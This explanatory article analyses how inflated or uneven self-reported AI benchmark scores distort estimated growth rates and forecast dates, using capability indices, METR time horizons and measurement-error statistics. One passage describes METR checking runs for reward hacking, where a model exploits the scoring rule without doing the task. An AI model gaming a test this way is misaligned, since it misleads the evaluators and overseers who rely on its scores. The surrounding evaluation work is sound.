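# How bias in AI developers' self-reported evaluation results affects estimates of progress

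## What are self-reported evaluation results, and how do they become a trend?

When an AI company releases a new model, it usually publishes the model's scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. A result is self-reported if the developer measured and published it, and independent if it comes from any other body. Analysts plot both kinds against the models' release dates and draw a trend line through the points to estimate how fast AI is improving and when it might reach a given level. Developers have a commercial interest in high scores, so some of the scores they report may be too high. Whether this distorts the estimate depends on the size of the excess and, above all, on whether it changes over time.

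### From a test to a published score

In October 2024, Anthropic released a new version of its model Claude 3.5 Sonnet and claimed an accuracy of 65% on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult multiple-choice questions with four options each. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, ran the same model on the same questions 16 times and found an average accuracy of 55%, give or take 3 points.

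A developer makes several choices before reporting a number like 65%. It can pick from dozens of benchmarks and leave out those on which a rival does better. In *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* (2024), the safety researcher Lawrence Chan noted that OpenAI's announcement of GPT-4o covered only six of the ten standard benchmarks in Anthropic's earlier announcement of Claude 3. He suspected that GPT-4o did worse on the other four, but had no proof.

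The next element is the harness, which is the software, prompts, tools and computing budget the tester uses to run the model. GPQA Diamond needs only a simple harness, but when Epoch AI compared four widely used pieces of testing software for a newsletter post, the prompt wording differed in each, and the default "temperature", which controls how random the model's answers are, ranged from 0 to 1. Changing these settings for one open model, gpt-oss, gave average scores between 74% and 80%. The harness matters far more on agentic benchmarks, where a model works through many steps with tools. Epoch AI found that on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems, changing the software that operates the model made a difference of up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking.

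A developer can therefore publish an accurate number that makes its model look better than it is. OpenAI reported that GPT-4o scored 88.7% on MMLU, a large multiple-choice test. It got this score by prompting the model to reason step by step. As Chan pointed out, the comparison models in the same chart were not prompted this way, and under their conditions GPT-4o scored 87.2%.

The score then appears on the launch page. In September 2026, for instance, OpenAI reported that its new GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, compared with 65.7% for its GPT-5.6 Sol. Others then copy the score into databases, news articles and charts.

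### Bias and noise

A simple identity helps to keep track of what can go wrong on the way:

reported score = true score + bias + noise

The true score here is the average that the model would get on an unlimited number of fresh tasks of the same kind, under one fixed harness. Nobody observes it directly, and it depends on which harness one takes as the standard.

Noise is the variation in scores that comes from chance. A model may answer the same question correctly on one run and wrongly on the next, and a different set of questions would have given a slightly different score. GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, so a single run scoring near 77% has a standard error of about 3 percentage points (the square root of 0.77 × 0.23 / 198), if the questions are treated as independent draws. This is why Epoch AI did not count the spread from 74% to 80% as a significant difference. Noise raises scores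 as often as it lowers them, and it shrinks when the evaluation is repeated and the results are averaged.

Bias is the part of the error that remains however many times a test is repeated, because it pushes the result in the same direction each time. Anthropic's and Epoch AI's scores for Claude 3.5 Sonnet differ by ten points, more than three times Epoch AI's margin of error, so chance probably doesn't explain the gap. Epoch AI attributed it to evaluation settings but could not trace it further, because those who run benchmarks often do not publish their prompt and temperature. Such a gap can arise without dishonesty. Chan considers outright fraud rare and specific claims about benchmark scores "almost always correct", but the comparison built on those claims is misleading. A ten-point gap is also not typical of this test, GPQA Diamond. In its newsletter post, which covers newer models, Epoch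 AI wrote that developers' scores on the test match independent runs.

### From many scores to one index

A single benchmark is rarely useful for long enough to show a trend. Early models all score near 0% on a hard test, and later models all score near 100% on an easy one, so analysts can't tell from these scores which models are better. A capability index addresses this by combining results from many benchmarks into one number per model.

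The best-known example is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which draws on 41 benchmarks according to Epoch AI's *Overview* of it. Its inputs are Epoch AI's own runs together with scores from outside, including some that developers published in their technical reports. The index rests on one formula, which Epoch AI's *Methodology* takes from item response theory, a technique for comparing students who sat different exams:

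score = σ(α × (C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

C is the model's capability, which is its ECI value. D is the benchmark's difficulty, on the same scale as C. α is the benchmark's slope, which measures how sharply scores rise as capability passes the difficulty. σ is the sigmoid, an S-shaped function that turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%.

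Epoch AI gives the example of WeirdML and ARC-AGI, two benchmarks with the same difficulty (145.4) but different slopes. To raise its score from 20% to 80%, a model needs about 35 more index points on WeirdML, which has a slope of 0.08, and about 13 more on ARC-AGI, which has a slope of 0.21.

The formula becomes a straight line on the logit scale, the logarithm of the odds of success:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α × (C − D)

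where p is the score as a fraction. This scale stretches differences near 0% and 100%. Going from 50% to 55% is a step of 0.20 logits, while going from 90% to 95% is a step of 0.75, so five extra points mean much more near the top. The two results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 65% and 55%, lie 0.42 logits apart. If a single benchmark decided the index, a difference of that size would be worth about 5 index points at WeirdML's slope and 2 at ARC-AGI's. With many benchmarks in the mix the effect of any one score is smaller.

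Epoch AI estimates every capability, difficulty and slope together, using only the scores and not release dates or computing power. Part of the excess in an inflated score can therefore end up in the estimates for the benchmark rather than in the model's estimated capability. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch AI fixes them by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Comparisons between models and changes in the trend's steepness are meaningful, but according to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, neither a single value nor the steepness means anything by itself.

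### The line, its slope and the doubling time

Analysts commonly draw the trend by fitting a line to only the frontier series, the models that each set a new best score when they came out.

A fitted line has a level, its height at a chosen date, and a slope, its rise per year. (This slope is different from the slope α of a benchmark.) In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper behind the ECI, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) fitted such a line on an earlier version of the scale, where GPT-4.5 stands at 2.09 and GPT-5 at 2.65. They estimated that frontier capability rose by 0.55 units a year, roughly the difference between those two models, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.45 to 0.67. Extending the line three years, they forecast about 4.4 units by October 2028. The effect of an error in the slope grows with the length of the forecast. Over three years, the two ends of the interval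 lead to forecasts 0.66 units apart, more than the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

When a quantity grows exponentially, analysts fit the line to its natural logarithm. The quantity's doubling time is then ln 2 divided by the slope.

The time horizon is the measure for which people most often cite a doubling time. METR, an independent evaluator, introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). METR pays skilled professionals to do a range of tasks, mostly in software, and times them. It then runs a model on the same tasks and fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the time the task takes a human. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which that chance falls to 50%. This length is human working time, not the time the model spends on the task. To estimate the trend, METR keeps only the models whose horizon exceeded all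 earlier ones, as in *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025).

In an update of January 2026, METR (2026) gave a doubling time of 196 days for the whole period since 2019 and 89 days since 2024. The first figure means growth of about 3.6 times a year and the second about 17 times, so a modest-looking change in doubling time is a very large change in the forecast. (METR corrected a statistical mistake in its measurements that March, so these values are not its last word.)

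The slope of this trend is also open to dispute, even though no developer supplied the scores behind it. For the same update, METR enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. Lower estimates for old models and higher ones for new models made the trend steeper, and the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days. METR thinks the new tasks probably follow a slightly different distribution of difficulty.

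The index and the time horizon agree fairly well where they overlap. Ho and colleagues predicted the logarithm of a model's time horizon from its capability score with an R² of 0.85 (1 would be a perfect fit). By their conversion, a gain of 0.55 units a year on the index corresponds to the time horizon doubling every four to five months.

### Why analysts use developers' numbers at all

Every trend could be built the way METR builds its own, without self-reported results, but this would take longer, and METR doesn't measure every model. A developer's scores are available on the day of release, whereas a METR measurement typically takes at least one to two weeks because it involves about 1,000 separate runs, checks for cheating and, often, restarts after breakdowns. After its update of May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and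 GPT-5.5 among recent models without a measurement, and cautioned against treating the page as a complete record.

For some models, outsiders can never supply the missing results. Epoch AI notes that Google's PaLM and DeepMind's Gopher were only run internally, so it cannot test them. Other models are no longer publicly available, which is one reason METR re-estimated only 14 of 33 models in January 2026. The early part of a long trend therefore often depends on results recorded at the time.

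Coverage is thin for current models too. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, assembled public results for 49,865 combinations of a model and a benchmark. For 98.2% of them, only one party had reported a score. That party could be the developer or an independent leaderboard, so the figure is not the share of self-reported results. Reporting by the developer alone was most common on agentic benchmarks (15.1%) and general ones (12.5%), and very rare on safety benchmarks (0.8%). Only 180 combinations, fewer than four in a thousand, had results from both a developer and an outsider. Not all of these are matched pairs, meaning two results obtained under comparable settings. The developers' entries included none of the basic test settings, such as temperature, and the outsiders' entries included only 16.6% of them, so it is often impossible to check whether the settings were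 comparable.

Independent testing is also expensive. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, an academic project, spent about $40,000 to run nine models once on nine agentic benchmarks, and running them eight times to reduce noise would have cost around $320,000, according to Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026). A single run of Claude Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games, cost $20,700, about half of that $40,000, according to the newsletter article *Claude Debuts Another Opus*. Developers can afford these tests, and they already have most of the results because they test during development.

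An index that combines benchmarks needs a lot of data, because it can only compare benchmarks that have models in common. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, at most a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. Excluding self-reported scores from a dataset like this leaves more gaps and makes the estimates less certain.

### A reporting gap is not an inflated test

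People who worry about inflated scores often mean one of two things. The developer's score may be higher than an outsider would obtain on the same test, or the test may overstate what the model can do, in which case the outsider's score is also too high.

The identity above shows why it matters to keep these apart. Split the bias in a developer's score into a reporting bias, which comes from the developer's own choices, and a test bias, which affects anyone who uses the benchmark. Then:

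developer's score = true score + reporting bias + test bias + noise

outsider's score = true score + outsider's own bias + test bias + noise

The reporting gap is the developer's score minus the outsider's. Subtracting cancels the true score and the test bias, which leaves the reporting bias minus the outsider's own bias, plus some noise from both scores.

Contamination, the presence of test questions or close copies of them in a model's training data, is the standard example of a test bias. Suppose a model would answer 60% of fresh questions correctly but has memorised the answers to a quarter of the benchmark. It gets that quarter right, plus 60% of the rest, and scores 70%. If the developer publishes that score and an independent laboratory repeats the test and gets the same result, the reporting gap is zero, even though the score is ten points too high. Epoch AI warns that contamination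 could inflate scores in its own independent runs, especially on the mathematics test MATH Level 5.

Epoch AI makes the same distinction in its remedies for the index. To correct for developers who publish only their best results, it relies on its own evaluations and on independent leaderboards, which publish results whatever the outcome. It offers no similar remedy for developers who optimise their models for particular benchmarks, and accepts that the index will overestimate some models.

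Outside evaluators can reduce test bias only if they look at more than the final score. METR searches its runs for reward hacking, where a model exploits the scoring rule without doing the task, and human reviewers then decide which runs to rescore. If METR had simply rerun the test without this check, those runs would have counted as successes.

Independent tests can also be biased, usually because they bring out less than the model can do. Failed connections and cut-off answers count as wrong answers unless someone catches them. According to Epoch AI, the Chinese developer MiniMax reported that its model's score on tau-bench, a test with a simulated customer, differed by 23 percentage points depending on whether the tester used MiniMax's own interface or the generic one that many evaluators use. An evaluator who used the generic interface could have found a reporting gap of that size even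 if MiniMax had exaggerated nothing.

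## Does constant inflation leave the growth rate intact?

If every developer's score is too high by the same amount, the trend line is too high but still shows the correct growth rate. Every date forecast from it is therefore too early by the same interval. This holds only if the inflation is constant on the scale the analyst uses to draw the line, and inflation that is constant on one scale is usually not constant on another.

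### The slope and the date

Suppose true scores rise along a straight line, a + bt, where t is the time in years, a is the score at the start and b is the gain per year. Developers add the same amount c to every score:

reported score = a + bt + c

Adding c to every score gives a line with the same slope b and a higher starting point, a + c. This also holds when the scores are noisy. Least squares, the usual way of fitting a line, calculates the slope from each score's distance to the average score, and these distances don't change because the average also rises by c. The frontier series still contains the same models, since a model that set a record before the addition still sets one after it. The scatter of the points around the line doesn't change either, so a close fit is not evidence that the scores are right.

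Forecast dates do change. The true scores reach a threshold S at t = (S − a) / b, and the reported scores reach it at t = (S − a − c) / b. The difference is:

date error = c / b

With 5 points of inflation and a trend of 20 points a year, the forecast date is three months (5/20 of a year) too early. If the true score is 40% today, it will reach 80% in 24 months, but a forecaster who starts from the reported 45% expects it to do so in 21.

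The threshold S has dropped out of the formula, so the error is three months however distant the threshold is. An error in the slope, however, produces a larger timing error for more distant thresholds. A forecaster who starts from the correct 40% but believes that scores rise by 25 points a year will be 2.4 months early for a threshold of 60% and 4.8 months early for 80%.

The same inflation shifts the date more when progress is slow, because b is in the denominator. If scores rise by 5 points a year, 5 points of inflation shift the date by one year.

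METR found a case where success rates differed between two groups of tasks but grew by the same amount. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, METR rated its tasks for "messiness", meaning features of real work such as unclear goals or a changing environment. Models did worse on the messier tasks, but on tasks that take people less than an hour, success rates in both the messier and the tidier group rose by 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025. Testing only the tidier tasks would have overestimated the success rate but still measured its growth correctly.

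### Exponential trends and the factor of ten

For a quantity that grows exponentially, such as the time horizon, the equivalent of adding a constant is multiplying by one. Let the true horizon start at H₀ and double every d months, and let every reported value be k times too long:

reported horizon = k × H₀ × 2^(t/d)

log₂(reported horizon) = log₂ H₀ + log₂ k + t/d

The extra term, log₂ k, doesn't depend on time, so the doubling time is still d. The date error is now:

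date error = d × log₂ k

The shift in the date equals the number of doublings in k times the doubling time. If horizons are overstated by a factor of two, the date moves earlier by one doubling time.

METR argued along these lines in a 2025 paper: even if the absolute measurements are off by a factor of 10, the trend leads in under a decade to AI agents that can do a large share of the software tasks that now take people days or weeks. In the post that announced the paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR wrote that an error of that size changes the arrival time "by around 2 years". The formula gives a similar figure at METR's long-run doubling time of seven months, since a factor of ten is 3.32 doublings, which take about 23 months. At a doubling time of four months, they take only 13.

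The argument is weaker for slow trends. In its comparison of domains, METR estimated a doubling time of about 3 months for a set of mathematics competition problems and about 20 months for Tesla's self-driving software. A tenfold error would move a date by 10 months for the mathematics problems and by five and a half years for the driving software.

METR's paper also compares errors in the level with errors in the doubling time. OpenAI's model o1 had a time horizon of 39 minutes, about eight doublings short of one working month (167 hours). At a doubling time of 218 days, those eight doublings take 4.8 years. If o1's true horizon were half as long, models would need one more doubling and would reach one month 0.6 years later. If the true doubling time were twice as long, they would reach it 4.8 years later.

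METR was writing about measurement error in general, and it runs the models itself rather than relying on developers' reports. It also had a reason to expect errors that all models share. Tasks that take a person equally long can differ widely in difficulty for an AI. If METR picks easy ones, every model's horizon comes out too long, which is why METR is more confident in the slope than in any single model's horizon. There is no similar reason to expect shared errors in developers' reports, since each company chooses its own harness and benchmarks. The factor-of-ten argument therefore applies to self-reported results only if the companies inflate by about the same factor.

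Even METR's own errors have not been quite constant. In March 2026 it corrected its curve fitting, which had included a term that penalised steep curves. According to METR (2026), this term had lengthened the 50% horizons of strong models and shortened those of weak ones. The correction cut recent models' horizons by up to 20% and changed earlier ones less. The error was small, since a 20% cut is about a third of a doubling, or some six weeks at a doubling time of four months. In a separate post on the limits of its method, METR argued that even errors related to task length would barely affect the long-run doubling time, because its longest tasks are roughly 10,000 times as long as its shortest. It made an exception for the apparent acceleration in 2025, because the human times for most of the longest tasks are only estimates. If these are systematically wrong, METR could be misjudging how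 much progress sped up.

Time horizons can differ by a roughly constant factor between kinds of task. METR found that time horizons for operating a computer through its visual interface were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software and reasoning tasks, but doubled at a similar rate. It described computer use as about two years behind, which fits a gap of 5.3 to 6.6 doublings, or 21 to 27 months at four months per doubling. But METR doesn't know whether the gap between benchmarks and real work is also a constant factor or a difference in growth rate, so it's unclear whether the test bias shared by developers and outsiders distorts the trend.

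Both date formulas also assume that the trend continues as a straight line (on a logarithmic scale in the exponential case). *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fits four differently shaped trends to METR's measurements and finds that they fit about equally well but give very different forecasts. On a curved trend, the date error is the time the true series takes to cover the last stretch before the threshold, which is 3.32 doublings for a tenfold inflation. If progress had slowed by then to one doubling a year, the forecast would be more than three years early, even if the forecaster had foreseen the slowdown.

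### Constant on which scale?

Let the true score on a benchmark rise from 50% to 90%, while developers report 55% and then 95%. The inflation is 5 points both times, but whether it is constant depends on how the analyst measures progress:

| Measure of progress | True scores | Reported scores | Error in the growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain in percentage points | 40 | 40 | none |
| Gain in logits | 2.20 | 2.74 | 25% too high |
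| Fall in the error rate | fivefold (50% to 10%) | ninefold (45% to 5%) | 37% too high |
| Ratio of last score to first | 1.80 | 1.73 | 7% too low |

For the last two rows, the growth rate is the change in the logarithm. Plotting these reports in percentage points gives the right slope, but plotting them in logits makes progress look a quarter too fast, because the same 5 points make a larger difference in logits near the top of the scale.

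Inflation that is constant in logits makes gains measured in percentage points look too small. If inflation is 0.20 logits at every level, a true score of 50% is reported as 55% but a true score of 90% as only 91.7%, so a 40-point gain looks like 36.7 points. Inflation also can't stay constant in points indefinitely, because a developer can't report 102% for a model whose true score is 97%.

The effect of a constant cause of inflation on the growth rate depends on how it raises scores. If every model, like the one in the earlier example, has memorised the answers to a quarter of a benchmark, a true score of 50% becomes 62.5% and a true score of 90% becomes 92.5%. The inflation shrinks from 12.5 points to 2.5, so the reported gain is 30 points instead of 40, a quarter too low. The error rate, however, falls fivefold in both the true and the reported scores, because memorising a quarter of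 the answers removes a quarter of the errors at any true score.

The right measure depends on the analyst's question. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, imagine two software engineers who use coding agents. One checks the agent's work every few hours and cares how often it is correct, which can't exceed 100%. The other cares how long a task the agent can complete at a tolerable error rate, which has no upper limit. By the first measure, models built on a fixed budget eventually catch up with models whose budgets grow exponentially, but by the second, the better-funded models keep improving noticeably.

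The same thing happens with two measures calculated from the same answers. Accuracy cannot exceed 100%, but the logarithm of one over the error rate, which counts the "nines" in a reliability of 99% or 99.9%, has no upper limit. Fogelson and colleagues argue that this logarithm rises linearly with the logarithm of the computing power used in training. They discuss the gap between rich and poor developers, but the same arithmetic applies to the gap between a reported and a true score. If that gap is constant in nines, it shrinks toward zero in percentage points as both scores approach 100%.

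Logits have a direct connection with the time horizon. METR's curve for a model's chance of success p on a task of length t is:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = β × (log₂ h − log₂ t)

Here h is the model's 50% time horizon, and β measures how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. Adding a constant δ to the log odds on every task gives the same curve with a longer horizon, h × 2^(δ/β). If β is the same for all models, constant inflation in log odds therefore multiplies every time horizon by the same factor and leaves the doubling time intact. METR normally estimates a separate β for each model, but found that a single shared value better predicted results on unseen groups of tasks.

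The average β was about 0.6 in METR's original data. At that value, inflating results by 0.20 logits makes every horizon 26% longer and brings a forecast date forward by about six weeks if horizons double every four months. The effect of inflating success rates by 5 percentage points depends on the true rate. It corresponds to the same 26% increase on tasks where the true rate is 50%, but to a horizon more than twice as long where the true rate is 90%.

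### What a capability index absorbs

An index such as the ECI has an extra protection against constant inflation, because it estimates the difficulty of each benchmark from the same scores as the capability of each model. Suppose every score on one benchmark is too high by δ logits. In the formula behind the index, the reported log odds are then:

α × (C − D) + δ = α × (C − (D − δ/α))

The right-hand side describes a benchmark with the same slope α and a difficulty lower by δ/α. The benchmark therefore looks easier than it is, but the estimate of each model's capability C doesn't change. For WeirdML, with a slope of 0.08, an inflation of 0.20 logits would lower the estimated difficulty from 145.4 to 142.9. For ARC-AGI, with a slope of 0.21, the difficulty would fall by about 1. The capability estimates are unaffected even if inflation differs between benchmarks, as long as it is the same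 for all models on each one.

WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, is a harmless exception in the original version of the index. Adding the same number to all capabilities and all difficulties would not change the fit to the data, so Ho and colleagues fix the scale by setting WinoGrande's difficulty to zero and its slope to one. If WinoGrande scores were inflated, its difficulty could not fall, so all other difficulties and all capabilities would rise by δ instead. The distances between models and the slope of the trend would stay the same.

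In practice the absorption is not quite complete, because Ho and colleagues fit the scores themselves, not their log odds, and add a mild penalty that pulls the estimates towards zero. Inflation by a constant number of percentage points is harder to absorb, but the index can also adjust the benchmark's slope. In the example above, a 25% steeper slope and a lower difficulty reproduce the reported 55% and 95% exactly. The fit is slightly off between those scores. For a true score of 70%, the adjusted curve gives 78%, while the developer would report 75%. As long as other benchmarks constrain the estimates of the models' capabilities, most of the inflation is absorbed by this benchmark's estimated difficulty and slope.

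This protection fails when only some of the scores on a benchmark are inflated. For example, two equally capable models might have scores on the same benchmark, one reported by its developer and 0.20 logits too high, the other measured accurately by an outsider. The fit gives the benchmark a single difficulty for both models. It can lower that difficulty to offset part of the inflation, which makes the first model look better than it is and the second look worse. If this benchmark had a slope of 1 and nothing else entered the index, the two models would be 0.20 units apart. At the frontier's pace of 0.55 units a year, that is more than four months of progress. It is also about the gap Ho and colleagues found between the best model and the tenth best.

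A model's scores on other benchmarks reduce the error caused by one inflated score. Ho and colleagues kept only models with scores on at least four benchmarks, so a model with one inflated score normally has three or more accurate ones. But if a developer inflates all of its model's scores and other developers don't, the data can't show whether the scores are inflated or the model is more capable.

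Partial inflation is a realistic worry for this dataset, because the results that Ho and colleagues took from outside sources generally don't use the same harness for different models. It is therefore most plausible that every score on a benchmark is too high by the same amount when a single organization ran all the tests, in which case self-reporting is not the problem.

### What constant inflation still damages

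Even when constant inflation leaves the growth rate intact, every reported score is too high. This matters most where a score is supposed to trigger an action. According to METR's paper, many developers have committed to using measures of specific capabilities to decide which safeguards their models need. If a company sets such a limit at a score of 80% and its test reads 5 points too high, the safeguards take effect at a true score of 75%. That errs on the side of caution, but the score doesn't mean what the company and its regulators think it means.

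Forecast dates are wrong too, and how much this matters depends on how precise the forecast is. METR's tenfold error barely affects the forecast that AI agents will do weeks-long software tasks within a decade. But the same paper gives a central estimate of mid-2029 for a time horizon of one month, with an 80% interval about two years wide. Tenfold inflation would shift that estimate by 23 months, about the width of the interval. The interval accounts for chance in the choice of tasks, runs and models, but not for a level error common to all models.

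Constant inflation distorts comparisons with scores that are not inflated. If developers' scores are too high and human experts' scores are accurate, the date at which AI overtakes the experts on a benchmark comes too early, by the inflation divided by the yearly rise in scores. Comparisons between companies are more easily distorted because their models are close together. Ho and colleagues estimate that several leading laboratories are within a year of each other, and more likely within a few months. On a benchmark where scores rise by 20 points a year, a company that overstates its score by 5 points appears three months ahead of an equally good rival with accurate scores, which could be enough to change their ranking.

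The same problem arises within a single series if its source changes. An analyst might use independent results for older models and developers' own results for newer ones, which outsiders have not tested yet. Even if developers inflate every model's result by the same amount, the inflation adds a jump where the source changes, which makes the fitted line steeper.

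## Which patterns of uneven reporting change the growth rate, and by how much?

Inflation changes the estimated growth rate when it is correlated with time. A switch from independent to self-reported results makes the trend line too steep because all the inflated scores are recent. If they were early instead, the line would be too flat.

### The covariance rule

When an analyst fits a line by least squares, its slope is the covariance of the scores with the release dates, divided by the variance of the dates. Each reported score is the sum of a true score on the line a + bt, a bias and some noise, and the covariances add up in the same way:

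expected slope = b + Cov(time, bias) / Var(time)

The last term is the slope error. It is the slope one would get by plotting the biases alone against the release dates.

Errors in reported scores bias the estimated slope of scores over time by the slope from a regression of those errors on time. This follows from a standard result in the statistics of measurement error. Bound, Brown and colleagues (1989) give the general formula in *Measurement Error in Cross-Sectional and Longitudinal Labor Market Surveys*, which compares what American workers said they earned with company and Social Security records.

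Suppose four models come out a year apart and their scores are too high by 3, 4, 5 and 6 points. In that order, the slope is 1 point a year too high. In the reverse order, it is 1 point a year too low. In the order 4, 6, 3, 5, the slope is correct, although the average inflation is 4.5 points in all three cases.

Bias that varies from model to model but is unrelated to time makes the estimated slope less precise without changing its expected value. Suppose 12 models are spread evenly over three years, and the noise in each score has a standard deviation of 3 points. The standard error of the slope is then 1 point a year. If the developers' biases also vary, with a standard deviation of 4 points, the combined standard deviation is 5 points and the standard error rises to 1.7 points a year. With only a few models, the biases can also correlate with time by chance, as they would in many of the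 possible orders of the four models above.

Extra scatter particularly hampers attempts to detect a change in the growth rate. Ho and colleagues used artificial data to test how well their capability index could detect a sudden acceleration. When they raised the noise from half its baseline level to four times that level, detection took 4.1 times as long on average. When the artificial data contained no acceleration, their method still reported one 38% of the time.

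Random errors in the dates lower the estimated growth rate. The date is the explanatory variable, and random error in an explanatory variable shrinks the estimated slope towards zero, according to *Characterizing Measurement Error in the German Socio-Economic Panel* (2025). An analyst might introduce such errors by dating some models by their announcement and others by the day outsiders could use them. If the errors are random with a standard deviation of two months, the slope comes out about 8% too low in a two-year series and 1% too low in a five-year series. A delay that is the same for every model does not affect the slope.

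### Steady drift

If the average bias in reported scores grows by g points a year, the estimated growth rate is too high by g points a year. For example, if true scores rise by 15 points a year and the bias grows from 2 points to 8 over three years, reported scores rise by 17 points a year.

Whether the estimated growth rate is too high or too low depends on which way the error in the scores drifts over time, not on whether the scores themselves are too high or too low. *Twenty Years of High-Resolution Sea Surface Temperature Imagery around Australia* compared satellite measurements with readings from drifting buoys. The satellites read too cold throughout, but in two of three regions the error shrank by about 0.2°C per decade. The satellite record therefore probably overestimates the warming there, even though it underestimates the temperature. Similarly, outside testers who underestimated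 early models' capabilities and have since improved their methods would overestimate progress, even if none of their scores were too high.

### A sudden step

Bias can also change all at once. Mathiowetz, Brown and Bound, in *Measurement Error in Surveys of the Low-Income Population*, define bias as an error that is constant within a fixed set of survey conditions. Their example is a single question about family income that underestimated annual income by about 20% in an American survey. Rewording the question could change the error immediately. The bias in AI developers' reported results could change just as abruptly if they all adopted a new harness at about the same time.

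Suppose the bias rises by s points after a fraction p of a series that spans T years, with models spread evenly over the whole period. The average release date after the step is always T/2 later than the average date before it, so the covariance of time and bias is p(1 − p) × s × T/2. The variance of evenly spread dates is T²/12. Dividing one by the other gives:

slope error = 6p(1 − p) × s / T

If reporting bias suddenly adds 4 points to scores halfway through a four-year series and stays at that level, the estimated slope is 1.5 points a year too high. Dividing the 4 points by four years would give an error of only 1 point a year. If the same increase comes 90% of the way through the series, the error is about 0.5 points a year, because few scores come after it.

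A one-time jump in inflation can look like faster progress. Suppose true scores rise by 10 points a year, and inflation jumps by 5 points at the end of the third year. An analyst who fits one line to the first two years and another to the next two finds growth of 10 points a year followed by 13.75. If the analyst fits a new line to the latest two years a year later, the jump is at the start of the window and the estimate falls back to 10.

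The analyst could recognise the step by fitting separate lines to the scores before and after it, which would be parallel and 5 points apart. But this takes several scores on each side, and there may be only two or three after a recent step. A late step can also look like a trend that curves upwards. In the reanalysis *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, a straight trend (on a logarithmic scale) reaches a time horizon of one month in September 2028, while an upward-curving one that fits about equally well reaches it in November 2027. A small late change in bias could change which of the two fits better.

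### Bias that depends on the score

Scores rise over time, so any bias that depends on the score also changes over time. If every developer overstates by 10% of the true score, the reported growth rate is also 10% too high. For example, if true scores on a benchmark start at 20% and rise by 10 points a year, reported scores start at 22% and rise by 11 points a year. The true scores reach 80% after six years, but a forecaster who extrapolates from the reported scores expects this after about five years and three months.

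Overstating time horizons by a constant percentage would not change their estimated growth rate, but an overstatement that grows with each doubling would make growth look faster. If ten true doublings are reported as eleven, a doubling time of 4 months looks like 3.6 months.

In surveys, errors are usually negatively correlated with the true value. Bound and colleagues found that high earners tended to understate their earnings relative to low earners. As a result, the estimated effect of other factors on earnings could be 10 to 17% too small. *Measurement error in survey data* (Bound, Brown and Mathiowetz, 2001), a later review of the field, reported that this negative correlation is quite often present.

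Benchmark scores have a built-in reason for the same pattern, since a developer has less room to exaggerate as the true score approaches 100%. The memorised answers in the earlier example had this effect. More generally, let a share m of true failures count as successes and a share f of true successes count as failures:

reported score = m + (1 − m − f) × true score

The measured growth rate equals the true rate multiplied by 1 − m − f, where m and f are the two scoring error rates. If a faulty scoring program passes 10% of wrong answers and rejects 5% of right ones, a rise from 50% to 90% is measured as a rise from 52.5% to 86.5%, or 34 points instead of 40. *Misclassification in Binary Choice Models* attributes to Hausman, Abrevaya and Scott-Morton (1998) the general result that, with yes-or-no outcomes, measured effects differ from true ones in proportion to the sum of the two error rates.

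The result holds only if error rates do not trend over time. If newer models are better at finding wrong answers that a faulty scoring program will accept, m rises. The inflation may then grow even though fewer true failures remain to be scored as successes. If m is 10% at a true score of 50% and 60% at a true score of 90%, the inflation rises from 5 points to 6.

### Developers that inflate by different amounts

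Even if each developer inflates its scores by a constant amount, the bias in the frontier series can change when the lead passes from one company to another. Suppose company A adds 6 points to every score and company B adds none. If B holds the record for the first two years and A for the next two, the bias rises by 6 points halfway through, and the fitted slope is 2.25 points a year too high. If A leads first, the slope is 2.25 points a year too low.

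When the lead changes often, the error is smaller, but it doesn't disappear in a short series. Suppose four record-setting models come out a year apart, alternating between developers and starting with B. The biases are then 0, 6, 0 and 6 points, and the slope is still 1.2 points a year too high. With eight models half a year apart, the error is about 0.6 points a year.

Fitting the line to all models instead of only the record holders would make it less sensitive to the order in which companies take the lead. The line would still be wrong if the companies' shares of releases changed over time.

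### A changing mix of sources

Analysts often combine sources with different levels of bias. Let self-reported scores be too high by c points on average and independent ones be correct, and let w be the share of self-reported scores among the models of a given date. The average bias on that date is then w × c. Even if c never changes, the bias drifts whenever w does:

slope error = c × Cov(time, w) / Var(time)

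If self-reported scores are 5 points too high and their share of the data falls steadily from 100% to 0% over four years, the average bias falls from 5 points to 0. The estimated slope is then 1.25 points a year too low, or too high by the same amount if the share rises from 0% to 100%. Fitting a line to only the self-reported scores, or only the others, would give the right slope.

Uneven reporting could plausibly bias the estimated growth rate in either direction. Using self-reports for discontinued models makes the long-run trend too flat, while using them for brand-new models makes it too steep.

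Inflated self-reports at the recent end of a series make the growth rate look too high, and this error recurs with every new generation of models. Suppose an analyst always has independent results except for the latest six months, where self-reports add 5 points. The estimated slope is then about 0.5 points a year too high in a five-year series and 2.8 points a year too high in a two-year series. Independent results later replace those self-reports and the estimate for that period falls, but by then the series ends with newer self-reports, so recent progress would always look faster than it turns out to have been.

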